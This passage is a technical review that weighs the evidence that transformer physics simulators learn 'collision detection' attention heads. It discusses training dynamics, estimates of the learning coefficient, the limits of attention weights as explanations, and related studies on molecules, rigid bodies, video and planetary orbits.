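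This rules out some crude failures, such as a network that has learned about the floor but not about contacts between discs. When the discs start spread evenly over the height of the box, their gravitational energy relative to the floor is about 4,400 in the study's units, and their kinetic energy is only about 64. Once they have piled up two or three layers deep, roughly 700 to 800 remains. If the network ignored contacts, the discs would fall through each other and all end up on the floor, with a total energy of about 300. The shortfall of 400 or more would be visible on the team's plot, whose scale runs to 5,000, so the networks must respond to other discs in some way.

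The check is much less sensitive to the details that matter for collision detection. If every disc sank an extra hundredth of a diameter into the pile, the overlap of a resting disc would roughly double and the contact forces would be badly wrong. But the energy would change by only about 6 units, so the energy curve would look almost perfect. A simulator that used a smooth repulsion starting slightly before contact could also pass. Averaging over starting states hides more errors, because simulations with too much energy can offset those with too little.

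The 2025 paper does not report the error on colliding discs alone. In their 2026 study, Hitchcock and colleagues tracked this error during training and found that it falls rapidly at a certain stage. This is better evidence that a network of this kind learns to resolve collisions than the energy curves are, but it does not identify which heads resolve them.

### No test of what the heads do for the prediction

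Hitchcock and colleagues (2025) did not ablate any collision detection head or patch its activations, so they did not measure how the predictions would change without it. They acknowledge that they did not consider how these heads interact with the rest of the model. Their other measurements show how the heads develop during training, including regular changes in the attention-distance correlation and in the shape of the loss around each head's parameters, but not how any head affects the predicted acceleration.

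Only attention moves information between discs, so some heads must carry what the network needs to compute contact forces. The heads that attend to touching discs are the obvious candidates, but we can't rule out the other 110. A head with small attention weights and large value vectors could score close to zero and still transmit much of the contact force.

In their 2026 study, Hitchcock and colleagues treat the parameters of all attention heads as a single component and link it to the network's growing ability to resolve collisions. They do not score or ablate individual heads or refer to the 2025 paper, so their study doesn't settle the matter either.

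Hitchcock and colleagues posted the 2025 paper on 16 April, and as of February 2026 its public record showed no revision and no link to code. Another group could use the published settings to train similar networks, but it would have to guess the scoring radius. No such replication appears to have been published. Hitchcock's doctoral thesis may contain more detail. Its subject, according to the University of Melbourne's page *Rohan Hitchcock*, is physically informed architectures for speeding up particle-based models.

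The closest independent result comes from a transformer that predicts video frames of simulated objects. *Video Prediction of Dynamic Physical Simulations With Pixel-Space Spatiotemporal Transformers* (2025) maps one attention head that becomes more active when a ball hits the wall of its box and when two balls approach and collide, and less active afterwards. This is similar to the particle simulator finding but doesn't replicate it, because the network and its input are very different. The evidence is pictures of a single selected head, which may also be responding to nearness, since it is active during the approach as well as the impact.

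## How do these heads form during training?

None of the collision detection heads exists at the start of training. To follow their development, Hitchcock and colleagues took copies of each network from many points in training and computed a second measure for each head, the attention-distance correlation:

c(w) = average, over all pairs of different discs i and j, of corr(distance(i, j), weight(i, j))

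Here w stands for the network's parameters at that point in training, weight(i, j) is the same attention weight as in the collision detection score, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient across the states in the data. c is negative if the head gives closer discs more weight, and near zero if its weights don't depend on distance.

The correlation c doesn't measure how well a head detects contact. A perfect contact test gives zero weight to a disc whether it is two diameters away or twenty, so its weights follow distance only loosely. In a settled pile, where about one pair in twenty touches, a perfect test would by a rough estimate have a c between −0.2 and −0.3. A head that attended to every disc within two diameters would have a c of −0.4 or lower. A c that moves toward zero can therefore mean that a head is becoming more selective.

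### Power laws in the correlation

Once a head detects collisions, the size of its correlation, |c|, shrinks in a regular way. On a graph of |c| against the training step t, with both axes logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line. This corresponds to a power law:

|c| = A × t^(−α)

In 44 of the 50 collision detection heads, |c| falls as a power law, and it falls faster when the exponent α is larger. In three of the other six, |c| grows instead, and the last three show no clear power law. None of the 110 remaining heads follows a power law. The shape of this curve therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly, although the team picked out the straight stretches by eye.

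The table gives six of their 45 fits. (One head has two.) The last column follows from the fitted curves.

| Head | Steps fitted | Exponent α | R² | Fitted change in \|c\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 0, layer 3, early | 4,352–12,032 | 0.321 ± 0.014 | 0.954 | 0.30 to 0.22 |
| Same head, later | 14,976–64,000 | 0.082 ± 0.002 | 0.961 | 0.21 to 0.19 |
| Run 3, layer 4 | 22,121–64,000 | 0.367 ± 0.005 | 0.982 | 0.33 to 0.22 |
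| Run 3, layer 2 | 13,696–64,000 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.788 | 0.24 to 0.22 |
| Run 2, layer 2 | 4,397–5,609 | 0.846 ± 0.145 | 0.893 | 0.24 to 0.20 |
| Run 3, layer 3 | 3,584–5,994 | 0.389 ± 0.118 | 0.525 | 0.21 to 0.17 |

R² is the share of the variation in log |c| that the straight line explains. It exceeds 0.9 in 25 of the 45 fits and drops to 0.525 in the worst. The largest exponents are also the least certain, because ten of the 11 above 0.5 come from stretches of fewer than 3,000 steps. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated as if the errors at different checkpoints were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters, so their errors are probably related, which would make the true margins wider.

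The fits also show roughly when the heads enter their power law. Seven of the ten listed heads in the second layer do so by about step 6,100, but none of the 18 in the fourth layer does before step 15,700. The later heads may need information that the earlier ones write to the residual stream, but the team did not study how the formation of one head affects another.

### From partial to full detector

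The first two rows of the table describe a single head whose behaviour changed during training. At first it attended to touching discs only below a certain height in the box. Between steps 12,000 and 15,000 it became a mostly universal detector, and the exponent fell from 0.32 to 0.08. Hitchcock and colleagues show the attention pattern before and after the change, so in this case the bend in the curve matches a visible change in what the head attends to.

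This head shows that a head can begin with a rule for one region and later extend it, presumably because most contacts occur near the bottom of the box and a rule that works there already removes much of the error. But it is the only head with two power laws, and many partial heads remained partial at the end of training, so we can't conclude that partial heads generally turn into full ones.

### Why a flat minimum slows convergence

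The team explain the power laws by the shape of the loss around each head's parameters. Training moves the parameters downhill, and the movement slows as the slope flattens. Take a single parameter x whose best value is 0, and write x′ for its rate of change. If the loss is (r/2)x², an ordinary bowl, the slope is rx and

x′ = −r x, so x shrinks like e^(−rt)

If the loss is ¼x⁴, which is much flatter at the bottom, then

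x′ = −x³, so x shrinks like 1/√(2t)

With r = 1 and a start at x = 1, the first parameter falls to 0.01 after 4.6 units of time, while the second takes about 5,000. The second has a degenerate minimum, meaning the curvature there is zero, and its path on a log-log plot approaches a straight line with α = ½.

A flat direction alone doesn't produce a power law. If the loss is ½x² and a second parameter y has no effect on it, the minimum is a flat-bottomed valley, but x still converges exponentially. A power law requires a direction in which the loss does rise, only more slowly than a bowl would. Mathematicians describe this with the Łojasiewicz exponent θ, which relates the slope near a minimum to the height above it. It equals ½ for bowls and smooth valleys and approaches 1 for ever flatter minima. When θ is above ½, the theory gives convergence at least as fast as a power law with

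α = (1 − θ)/(2θ − 1)

For x⁴, θ is ¾.

Hitchcock and colleagues hypothesise that a forming head moves in a degenerate "effective potential" of this kind, and that the head with two power laws passed from one such potential to another. If so, each halving of an error that shrinks with α = 1 requires doubling the total training, and structures that form early end up much better developed than late ones. There are reasons to doubt that the fits support this hypothesis.

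One problem is that the team fitted |c| itself, as if its final value were zero. The theory describes how fast a quantity approaches its limit, so the power law should appear in the gap between c and its final value. A head that still singles out touching discs after long training should have a correlation well away from zero. In 17 of the 44 heads, the fitted stretch ends before training does, apparently because |c| stops changing. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.082 would mean that |c| halves only after 4,700 times as much training. In the one-parameter example, an exponent that small would require a loss as flat as x¹⁴.

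An exponential decay towards 0.184 with a time constant of 24,000 steps fits that head about as well as the power law does. The two curves differ by at most 0.001 from step 14,976 to the end, which by a rough estimate is less than the scatter of the measurements around the fit. Every fitted stretch covers less than a fivefold range of t, which is too short to tell many such curves apart.

The optimiser is another complication, because the theory assumes that parameters move at a speed proportional to the slope, but the team trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's slope by a running average of its recent size. Without noise, this division would largely cancel the slowdown near a flat minimum. In real training, much of that average is noise, so the slowdown could persist, but the team's appeal to a "stochastic version" of the theory is a conjecture.

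### The local learning coefficient

The team also measured degeneracy more directly, with the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how quickly the set of good parameters around a minimum shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

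For the loss x², the values of x with loss below ε form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. For x⁴ the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks 100-fold and the second only tenfold. A minimum that is quadratic in all d parameters has λ = d/2, the largest possible value, and degeneracy lowers it. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ but doesn't cause power-law convergence, so a low λ alone isn't evidence for a power law.

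Nobody can compute this volume exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint w₀, they let the parameters wander in small steps:

change in w = −(s/2) × [γ(w − w₀) + nβ × (slope of the loss at w)] + random noise

The slope pulls the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them around. The step size s also sets the strength of the noise, and nβ sets how strongly the loss counts against it. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Once the walk has settled, the estimate is

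λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w₀)

Where the loss is flat around the parameters, the noise can move them far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is small. Hitchcock and colleagues let only one head's parameters move in each walk, which took 10,000 steps, and discarded the first 9,000. They averaged over eight walks for the head with two power laws and four for the others. With their nβ of 1,385, a coefficient of 10 corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 0.007.

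A head in this network has about 8,000 weights under the usual layout, so λ would be about 4,000 if the loss were shaped like an ordinary bowl. The team's graph of λ for the head with two power laws only goes up to 12. So at the distances the walk explores, most changes to this head's weights barely affect the loss.

The team report that λ levels off while the correlation follows a power law. In the head that turned from a partial into a full detector, λ levelled off during the partial phase, then rose and levelled off again at a higher value. A higher λ means there are fewer ways to change the head without raising the loss, which is consistent with the head now having to work throughout the box.

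But this rise in λ doesn't fit easily with the effective-potential explanation. It suggests a less degenerate minimum, while the drop in α from 0.32 to 0.08 would suggest a flatter one, so the two measurements don't simply confirm each other. The two measures move together in the one-parameter examples, but they need not with thousands of parameters, and the team acknowledge that the general relationship is complex and not fully understood.

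The evidence for plateaus is also incomplete. The team could not find one set of sampling settings that worked for every collision detection head at every checkpoint, because the larger steps needed at early checkpoints made the walks diverge at later ones. The team therefore shows λ curves for only 21 of the 50 heads, and only one of those is in the second layer, where heads tend to develop early. There are no λ curves for heads that don't detect collisions, so it is unclear whether plateaus are specific to heads that do.

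### How reliable are the estimates?

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), two of the researchers involved in these methods, later compared five samplers in *From Global to Local*. They tested them on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in turn, and for which λ can be calculated exactly. Testing against known values is the best available check, because existing theorems on sampler convergence rely on conditions that probably fail for degenerate losses. The samplers recovered meaningful local information in networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

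The most accurate method was SGLD with RMSProp, which rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradient. Plain SGLD, which the 2025 simulator study used, can give plausible but inaccurate results without warning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found the RMSProp version better, again on deep linear networks, but Hoogland co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

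For most networks no exact value is available, so researchers judge the sampler's settings by how its walks behave. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers run the sampler over a grid of settings, plot the estimates and look for an "elbow" in the curve. Some of the walks in that paper's sweep diverged.

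In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and abruptly, begins to handle new ones. Changes in the estimated λ tracked the onset of this improvement. By their account, however, λ only shows which of several low-loss solutions is statistically preferred, while the optimiser's dynamics determine when a network moves from one to another.

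With plain SGLD and no exact values to check against, a single estimate of λ for a collision detection head means little. Changes in the estimate over training are more trustworthy when the settings are fixed. This supports the team's decision to use the same settings for all the heads they show, even though it forced them to leave out more than half. The plateaus are reasonable evidence that the loss landscape around those 21 heads stops changing much, but they don't show what the heads compute.

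### Shifting the data towards collisions

In their 2026 study, Hitchcock and colleagues used the same kind of sampling to connect the attention parameters to a physical quantity. They considered what would happen if states with strong collisions became slightly more common in the data. If q(x) is the original probability of a state x, the shifted one is

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) × exp(h × ψ(x))

where ψ(x) is the total spring force between discs. A small positive h favours states with a large total force, a negative h favours states with little, and h = 0 leaves the data as they are.

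The susceptibility χ measures how the expected loss of networks near a checkpoint responds to this shift:

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of E[φ(w)] with h, at h = 0)

Here φ(w) is the loss on the original data, and E averages over the parameters that the sampler visits. Nobody has to generate shifted data, because for large n the response is approximately

χ ≈ −Cov_w( φ(w), Cov_x( ψ(x), ℓ(x, w) ) )

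where ℓ(x, w) is the loss on a single state. The inner covariance is positive if a network makes larger errors on states with more collision force. The outer covariance compares this tendency with the overall loss across the perturbed networks.

A simplified case makes the sign easier to interpret. Suppose half of the states are quiet, with no contacts, and half are busy, all with the same total force F. Let Q and B be a perturbed network's average loss on the quiet and the busy states. The formula then reduces to

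χ = −(F/8) × (variance of B − variance of Q)

So χ is negative when small random changes to the parameters disturb predictions for busy states more than for quiet ones.

The team applied this to a disc simulator with 432,989 parameters, using the RMSProp version of SGLD. They ran 16 walks of 2,000 steps at each checkpoint and kept the last 200 steps of each. When they let only the attention heads' parameters vary, χ was positive early in training and turned negative as the loss on colliding discs fell rapidly. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret the positive phase as a period when the heads have not yet learned to resolve collisions and the network is suited to states with few collisions.

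When the team let all parameters vary, χ stayed flat, and they don't explain why. They also don't report χ for the MLPs alone, so the contrast doesn't establish that the signal is specific to attention.

The study's second experiment tests the method more strictly. A 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate grids of filled and empty squares with a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top. A version of χ indicated that sparser grids would help the model learn to form these paths, and retraining with more sparse grids did speed up learning. For the discs, the team report only the coincidence in time. They acknowledge that they did not systematically check whether the results depend on the sampler settings, and that they examined only two synthetic systems. Others have since used the method on much larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities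 in Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, again with the RMSProp sampler. This shows that the calculation is feasible at that scale, but doesn't test whether the disc result is accurate.

For the discs, the study adds evidence that the attention parameters as a whole start to matter for handling collisions at about the time the network gets better at handling them. The 2025 study didn't establish this, since attention weights alone don't show any effect on the loss. The result is roughly what one would expect, since only attention carries information between the discs.

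The result doesn't show which computation the network uses. The total spring force is proportional to the total overlap, and a network with a sharp contact test would probably produce the same change of sign as one that selects nearby discs and computes a smooth repulsion. The strongest forces arise while discs are landing on each other, so a shift towards states with a large total force also favours fast discs low in the box. The team let all 32 heads vary at once, so the change of sign can't be traced to the heads that attend to touching discs. The sampler can vary a single head, as the 2025 study did to estimate λ, but the team report no susceptibility for individual heads.

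## What can attention patterns show, and what can they not show?

The evidence for collision detection heads in the disc simulators is mainly attention weights, which show what discs a head draws on. To conclude that a head detects collisions, we also have to assume that it takes information relevant to contact from those discs, and that it attends to them because they touch rather than because they are near, slow or low in the box. Neither assumption is safe in general, although both are more plausible for some heads than for others.

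### What a weight leaves out

When a head updates disc i, the vector it adds because of disc j is

contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) × f(j)

where f(j) is disc j's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. An attention plot shows only the first factor, and so does the collision detection score. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product instead, because a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

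They applied this measure to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the lengths of f varied by about 22 per cent around their average. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. They also tested the measure on machine translation, by matching each English word to its German counterpart and comparing the results with reference pairs. The lengths matched the reference pairs better than the attention weights alone did.

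These figures come from language models and may not hold for discs, but they suggest how misleading a plot can be. If a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to nearby discs, the other 5 per cent can contribute more only if it goes to discs whose transformed vectors are over 19 times as long as those of the nearby discs. For a head with a score of 0.78, a factor of 3.6 is enough. A plot of a true collision detection head is therefore unlikely to mislead readers about which discs contribute most to that head's output. It can still mislead them about how much the head matters, because attention weights add up to the same total in every head, and one head's vectors may all be short compared with another's.

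The attention weight also doesn't show what information the head collects. Three heads could have the same attention plot even if one transmits the neighbours' positions, another their velocities, and the third only a constant for counting neighbours.

The length of a contribution is also an incomplete measure of its effect. Long contributions from a left and a right neighbour can cancel each other, another head can cancel them, or later layers may not respond to their direction.

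### Attention with nothing to collect

BERT has no null position, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Much of that attention goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that the attention weights on separators are very large, but that changing them hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when no other token is relevant.

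Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues support this. Separators with larger weights tend to have shorter transformed vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of weight and vector stays small. Ordinary words have almost no such relationship (−0.06). Researchers now use the term "attention sinks" for positions that attract attention in this way.

In the disc simulators, the null position is designed as a sink, so idle attention doesn't need to go to real discs, though it still can. A head switches off only if the scores of all 63 other discs are well below zero. If every score is −4, the real discs together still receive 54 per cent of the attention, and if every score is −2, they receive 90 per cent. These weights could be harmless if the value vectors they multiply are short.

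Idle attention might explain the odd patterns that even the true heads show near the top of the system. A simple check would be to compute the contributions there, which should be short if the attention is idle and long if the heads use information from discs that aren't touching.

### Vectors that already contain other discs

After the first attention layer, a disc's vector can contain information about any other disc. All the collision detection heads are in the second layer or later, so they work with these mixed vectors.

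Suppose three discs are stacked, with A resting on B and B resting on C. If a second-layer head adds information about C to B's vector, and a third-layer head then attends from A to B, A's vector may receive information about C, or even information about A itself that an earlier layer added to B's vector. The attention plot for the third layer would still show only a line from A to B.

Which disc a head attends to can also depend on computation in earlier layers. If a second-layer head and the MLP after it have already tested for contact, a third-layer head could use the result to attend only to touching discs. Its plot would look like perfect collision detection, even though the second layer did the test. An attention plot from a later layer can therefore show that the network has information about contact by that layer, but not where the network computed it.

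### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers disagreed publicly about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. These networks read a text word by word, then combine the resulting word vectors in a single attention step.

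Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same answer, we can't treat one of them as the reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed. No trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give nearly the same outputs with different attention. They also trained models with equal attention weights on all words. On some datasets, these did about as well as models with learned attention, so attention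 hardly mattered there.

In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. This network performed better with the original weights than with the alternatives, so the original weights contained useful information about the words. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. Attention weights can support a plausible account of a prediction even if other accounts are possible.

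Part of this dispute applies to simulators. In Jain and Wallace's networks, each word's vector already contained information about the surrounding words before the attention step, so attending to different words could give a similar result. The same can happen in the later layers of a disc simulator. Equal weights, however, would probably work badly for discs, because every disc would receive nearly the same average of all the others, and the network would have to recover an overlap of a hundredth of a diameter from that average. Selective attention as a whole therefore almost certainly matters in disc simulators, but the dispute is a reason not to assume that the weights of any particular head matter.

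Researchers still differ in how they treat attention weights in models of physical systems. A 2025 study of molecules uses them to measure how strongly atoms interact, whereas two 2026 studies, one on rigid bodies and one on video, present similar patterns with explicit warnings about interpreting them.

### What varies together with contact

In the disc simulators, all discs have the same diameter, so two discs touch exactly when their centers are within one diameter of each other. We therefore can't compare touching and separate pairs at the same distance. Attention that detects contact would differ from attention that favors nearby discs only in how sharply it changes with distance and where that change occurs. Contact is also correlated with height, speed and crowding, because most touching discs lie in a slow, crowded pile.

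Crowding lowers the weight on each neighbour, because neighbours share a disc's attention. At a score of 3, a lone neighbour gets a weight of 0.95, but each of four neighbours gets 0.25. The head applies the same test in the pile as in flight, but comparing average weights might suggest that it responds to contact less in the pile. It would be better to compare the scores before the softmax, since each depends only on the vectors of the two discs involved.

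In the molecular study, *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The network received atom types and coordinates, along with the molecule's charge and spin. Like the disc simulators, it received no list of neighbours.

Averaged over many molecules, attention fell with the distance r between two atoms, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones. Kreiman and colleagues point out that electrostatic forces also fall as 1/r² and energies as 1/r, and they interpret the weights as learned interaction strengths. But electrostatic forces can attract or repel, while attention weights are always positive. The curves are also averages, and individual heads can differ greatly from them. Some heads attend to atoms by rank, such as the few nearest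 regardless of distance, and some even attend more to distant atoms.

A head that attends to each disc's nearest neighbour, however far away it is, would be easy to mistake for a collision detector. In a settled pile, the nearest neighbour is nearly always touching the disc, so the attention plot would show links between touching discs. In free fall, the same head would link discs that are far apart. The disc study found partial heads that pick out touching discs only when the system has nearly settled, and these could be attending to the nearest neighbour rather than detecting contact.

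Kreiman and colleagues also report that attention drops off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, a range that designers of graph networks often choose as a cut-off. However, a 1/r² curve has no boundary, and falls fourfold between 3 and 6 ångströms and fourfold again between 6 and 12. The argument for collision detection heads similarly relies on a learned pattern that seems to match a boundary people already use.

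Such a curve is also a poor guide to where most of the attention goes. In evenly filled space, the number of atoms at distance r grows as r². If the weight on each atom falls as 1/r², the two effects cancel, and a thin shell of atoms 10 ångströms away receives as much total attention as an equally thin shell 2 ångströms away. The team also computed a better measure, the radius that contains 90 per cent of an atom's attention. In early layers, this radius hardly depended on how crowded the atom's surroundings were. In later layers, it grew when the surroundings were sparse.

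Their best evidence comes from an artificial task. They kept realistic molecular shapes but replaced the true energies with a simple sum over all pairs of atoms:

energy = sum of 1/r^α, with α = 1, 2 or 4

They trained transformers on each version and fitted an exponent to the resulting attention curve. The fitted exponents rose with the true ones (R² = 0.98), but a high R² is easy to get with only three true exponents. It is more convincing that the fitted exponents were far off for small models with little data and moved closer to the true ones as the models and datasets grew.

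The molecular shapes came from the same source in all three versions, so the differences between the attention curves must come from the interaction law, not from crowding. This makes it more plausible that a transformer trained on colliding discs would learn attention that reflects contact. All three laws are smooth, so the result doesn't show that this attention would have a sharp threshold. It also doesn't show that the network computes the energy from the attention weights.

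### Contact between rigid objects

The best-controlled comparison of attention and contact in a learned simulator appears to be in an appendix to *RigidFormer* (2026), from researchers at MIT and Meta. The simulator represents each rigid object as a single vector and passes information between objects through four layers with six attention heads each. The team ran it on 120 test scenes from each of three datasets and recorded the attention between each pair of objects, averaged over the heads and both directions.

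Two objects counted as touching if their surfaces were less than 1 cm apart. They counted as never close if the gap stayed above 10 cm from five frames before the measurement to five frames after it. The table shows how much attention touching objects received relative to objects that were never close, over roughly the first 100 frames, or 0.4 seconds.

| Dataset | Objects | All pairs | Pairs at the same distance |
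|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-B | 11 shapes, some complex | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| MOVi-Sphere | spheres | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| MOVi-A | cubes, cylinders and spheres | 1.28 | 1.22 |

Touching objects received more attention in every layer and on every dataset. The ratios remain above 1 in the last column, which compares pairs whose centres are equally far apart, so a general preference for objects whose centres are close can't explain the whole effect. The team still describe the results as correlations, and there are several reasons to agree.

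The comparison leaves out near misses, which is the biggest weakness in this evidence for collision detection. Two objects 3 cm apart belong to neither group. The ratios therefore show that touching objects get more attention than distant ones, but not that they get more than objects that almost touch. On MOVi-B, average attention grew as two objects approached each other, from 0.071 at gaps above 20 cm to 0.140 at gaps below 5 mm, as one would expect from a response to nearness. A contact test could produce the same two numbers, but only if attention stayed low until the last few millimetres, and the team don't report such a jump.

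Matching by distance also introduces a difference in size. When two spheres touch, their radii add up to the distance between their centres. If two other spheres have the same distance between centres but a wide gap between their surfaces, their combined radii must be smaller. The spheres in MOVi-Sphere have four different masses and two materials, which implies two sizes, and the network receives each object's mass as an input. A network that simply attended more to large or heavy objects could produce a ratio above 1 at matched distance. The team don't report a comparison that also matches size.

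RigidFormer's inputs also make the pattern harder to interpret. The input for each point on an object includes its displacement to the nearest point on another object or the ground, so an object's vector can encode that it is touching something before the first attention layer. If every other object attended more to such objects, touching pairs would have high average attention even if no head matched an object with the one it touches. The disc simulators don't have this problem, since their inputs contain nothing about neighbouring discs.

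One example scene suggests that the attention is at least partly specific to the colliding pair. Object A hits object B and later object C, and the attention rises within a few frames of each contact. The same scene shows that attention to the right object doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. A and B should separate after six frames, but in the model's simulation they remain in contact and overlap.

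The averages count every attention weight in full, regardless of how much of the head's output is passed on. In RigidFormer, a learned gate multiplies each head's output and can shrink it to almost nothing, so a head may attend strongly to a touching object but pass on very little. Adding the gate reduced the average position error after 100 frames from 0.259 to 0.161 metres.

Averaging across heads can also hide a sharp response in one of them. Suppose one of six heads gives a distant object 7 per cent of its attention and a touching one 49 per cent, while the other five give 7 per cent in both cases. The average then rises from 7 to 14 per cent, about the same as the increase on MOVi-B. So a few heads in RigidFormer could be as selective as the true heads in the disc simulators, despite the modest ratios. Testing this would require results for individual heads.

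Over all 476 steps of the simulation, about two seconds, the ratios fall to between 1.12 and 1.24. The team don't explain the decline. Accumulated errors may have taken the network into unfamiliar states. Or attention may respond more to collisions in progress than to lasting contact, and more of the later contacts may be between objects at rest.

### A hand and the object it moves

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a transformer trained on 868 hours of video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. The model receives one complete frame and a few small patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame.

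To test the model's understanding of physical interactions, Aw and colleagues used 100 pairs of frames in which a hand acts on one or two objects, for example by pushing one into the other. In the second frame, the model saw only the hand's new position and some patches at the border, which show that the camera has not moved. They measured how much a patch on the moved object attended to the hand, to the border patches and to randomly chosen patches. Averaged over all heads, attention in the deeper layers was strongest to the hand.

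They describe the hand as the cause of the motion and suggest that the model may have learned to attend to causes. But they caution that attention weights measure only indirectly what a model computes, and that further work would have to test whether these heads affect its predictions.

The comparison allows simpler explanations. The random patches came from the hidden part of the second frame, so they gave the model no image content. The border patches were visible, but they showed no change and were usually further from the object. The hand patches were visible and close to the object, and only they showed movement. A model that attended to nearby visible change would produce the same pattern without representing contact or cause.

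Some of the test scenes could help distinguish these explanations, because they contain a second object that the hand's action does not affect. If a patch on that object attended to the hand as strongly as a patch on the moved object does, the attention would depend little on which object the hand moves. The published analysis covers only patches on the moved object.

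## Can a network predict motion well without having learned the rule?

Accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the rule that produces the motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planetary positions very accurately without knowing anything about forces. Isaac Newton later supplied the law of gravitation, which explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

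For colliding discs, the rule would be a contact test and a force law that apply to every pair in the same way. Attention patterns can't show whether a network has learned such a rule, so researchers also study how networks behave on new tasks and in situations unlike their training data.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the next position in sequences of 1,000 observations. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

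The team then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new dataset, to output the gravitational force on each planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, scaled so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The network therefore only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and falls off as 1/r², but it predicted the forces at the other positions poorly. A much simpler method, which averaged the forces from the two most similar states it had seen, predicted the forces well when it received the true state of each system.

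In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions. It returned five different formulas, none close to Newton's, and three didn't include the distance. When run on the simpler method's predictions, it found the correct law every time.

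Vafa and colleagues got a different formula for each of five random samples of a single fine-tuned network's predictions. They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits these predictions. This is still a failure to recover Newton's law, though not evidence of five separate laws inside the network.

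Another possible objection is that a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network can't infer the mass, and hence the force, from the trajectory. The team partly addressed this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and symbolic regression again produced a nonsensical formula. The test with our own solar system avoids the problem because the scaling removes the mass.

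A harder objection to answer is that fine-tuning tests how easily a network adapts to a new output. A network could compute something equivalent to a force while predicting orbits, and fine-tuning might still fail to use it. The team chose this test because a network doesn't necessarily use a quantity that a probe can read from it.

### The reply: change what the network sees

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of this failure to the training set-up. The orbit network's designers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, rather than supplying coordinates as numbers. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came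 out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute 1/r² accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. These networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and the team added noise during training to make them more robust to their own errors. The team then varied how many past positions the networks received.

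| Positions visible | Probe for the force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted the orbits more accurately, which the team attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the network that represents the force less well.

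The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − Δt) has to supply the last term to predict well, so its activations almost have to contain the force. The probes show that this information is present, but not how the network computes it. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that their Newtonian network would pass it. Both teams agree that an ordinary transformer with a long history to draw on can predict orbits without adopting Newton's description.

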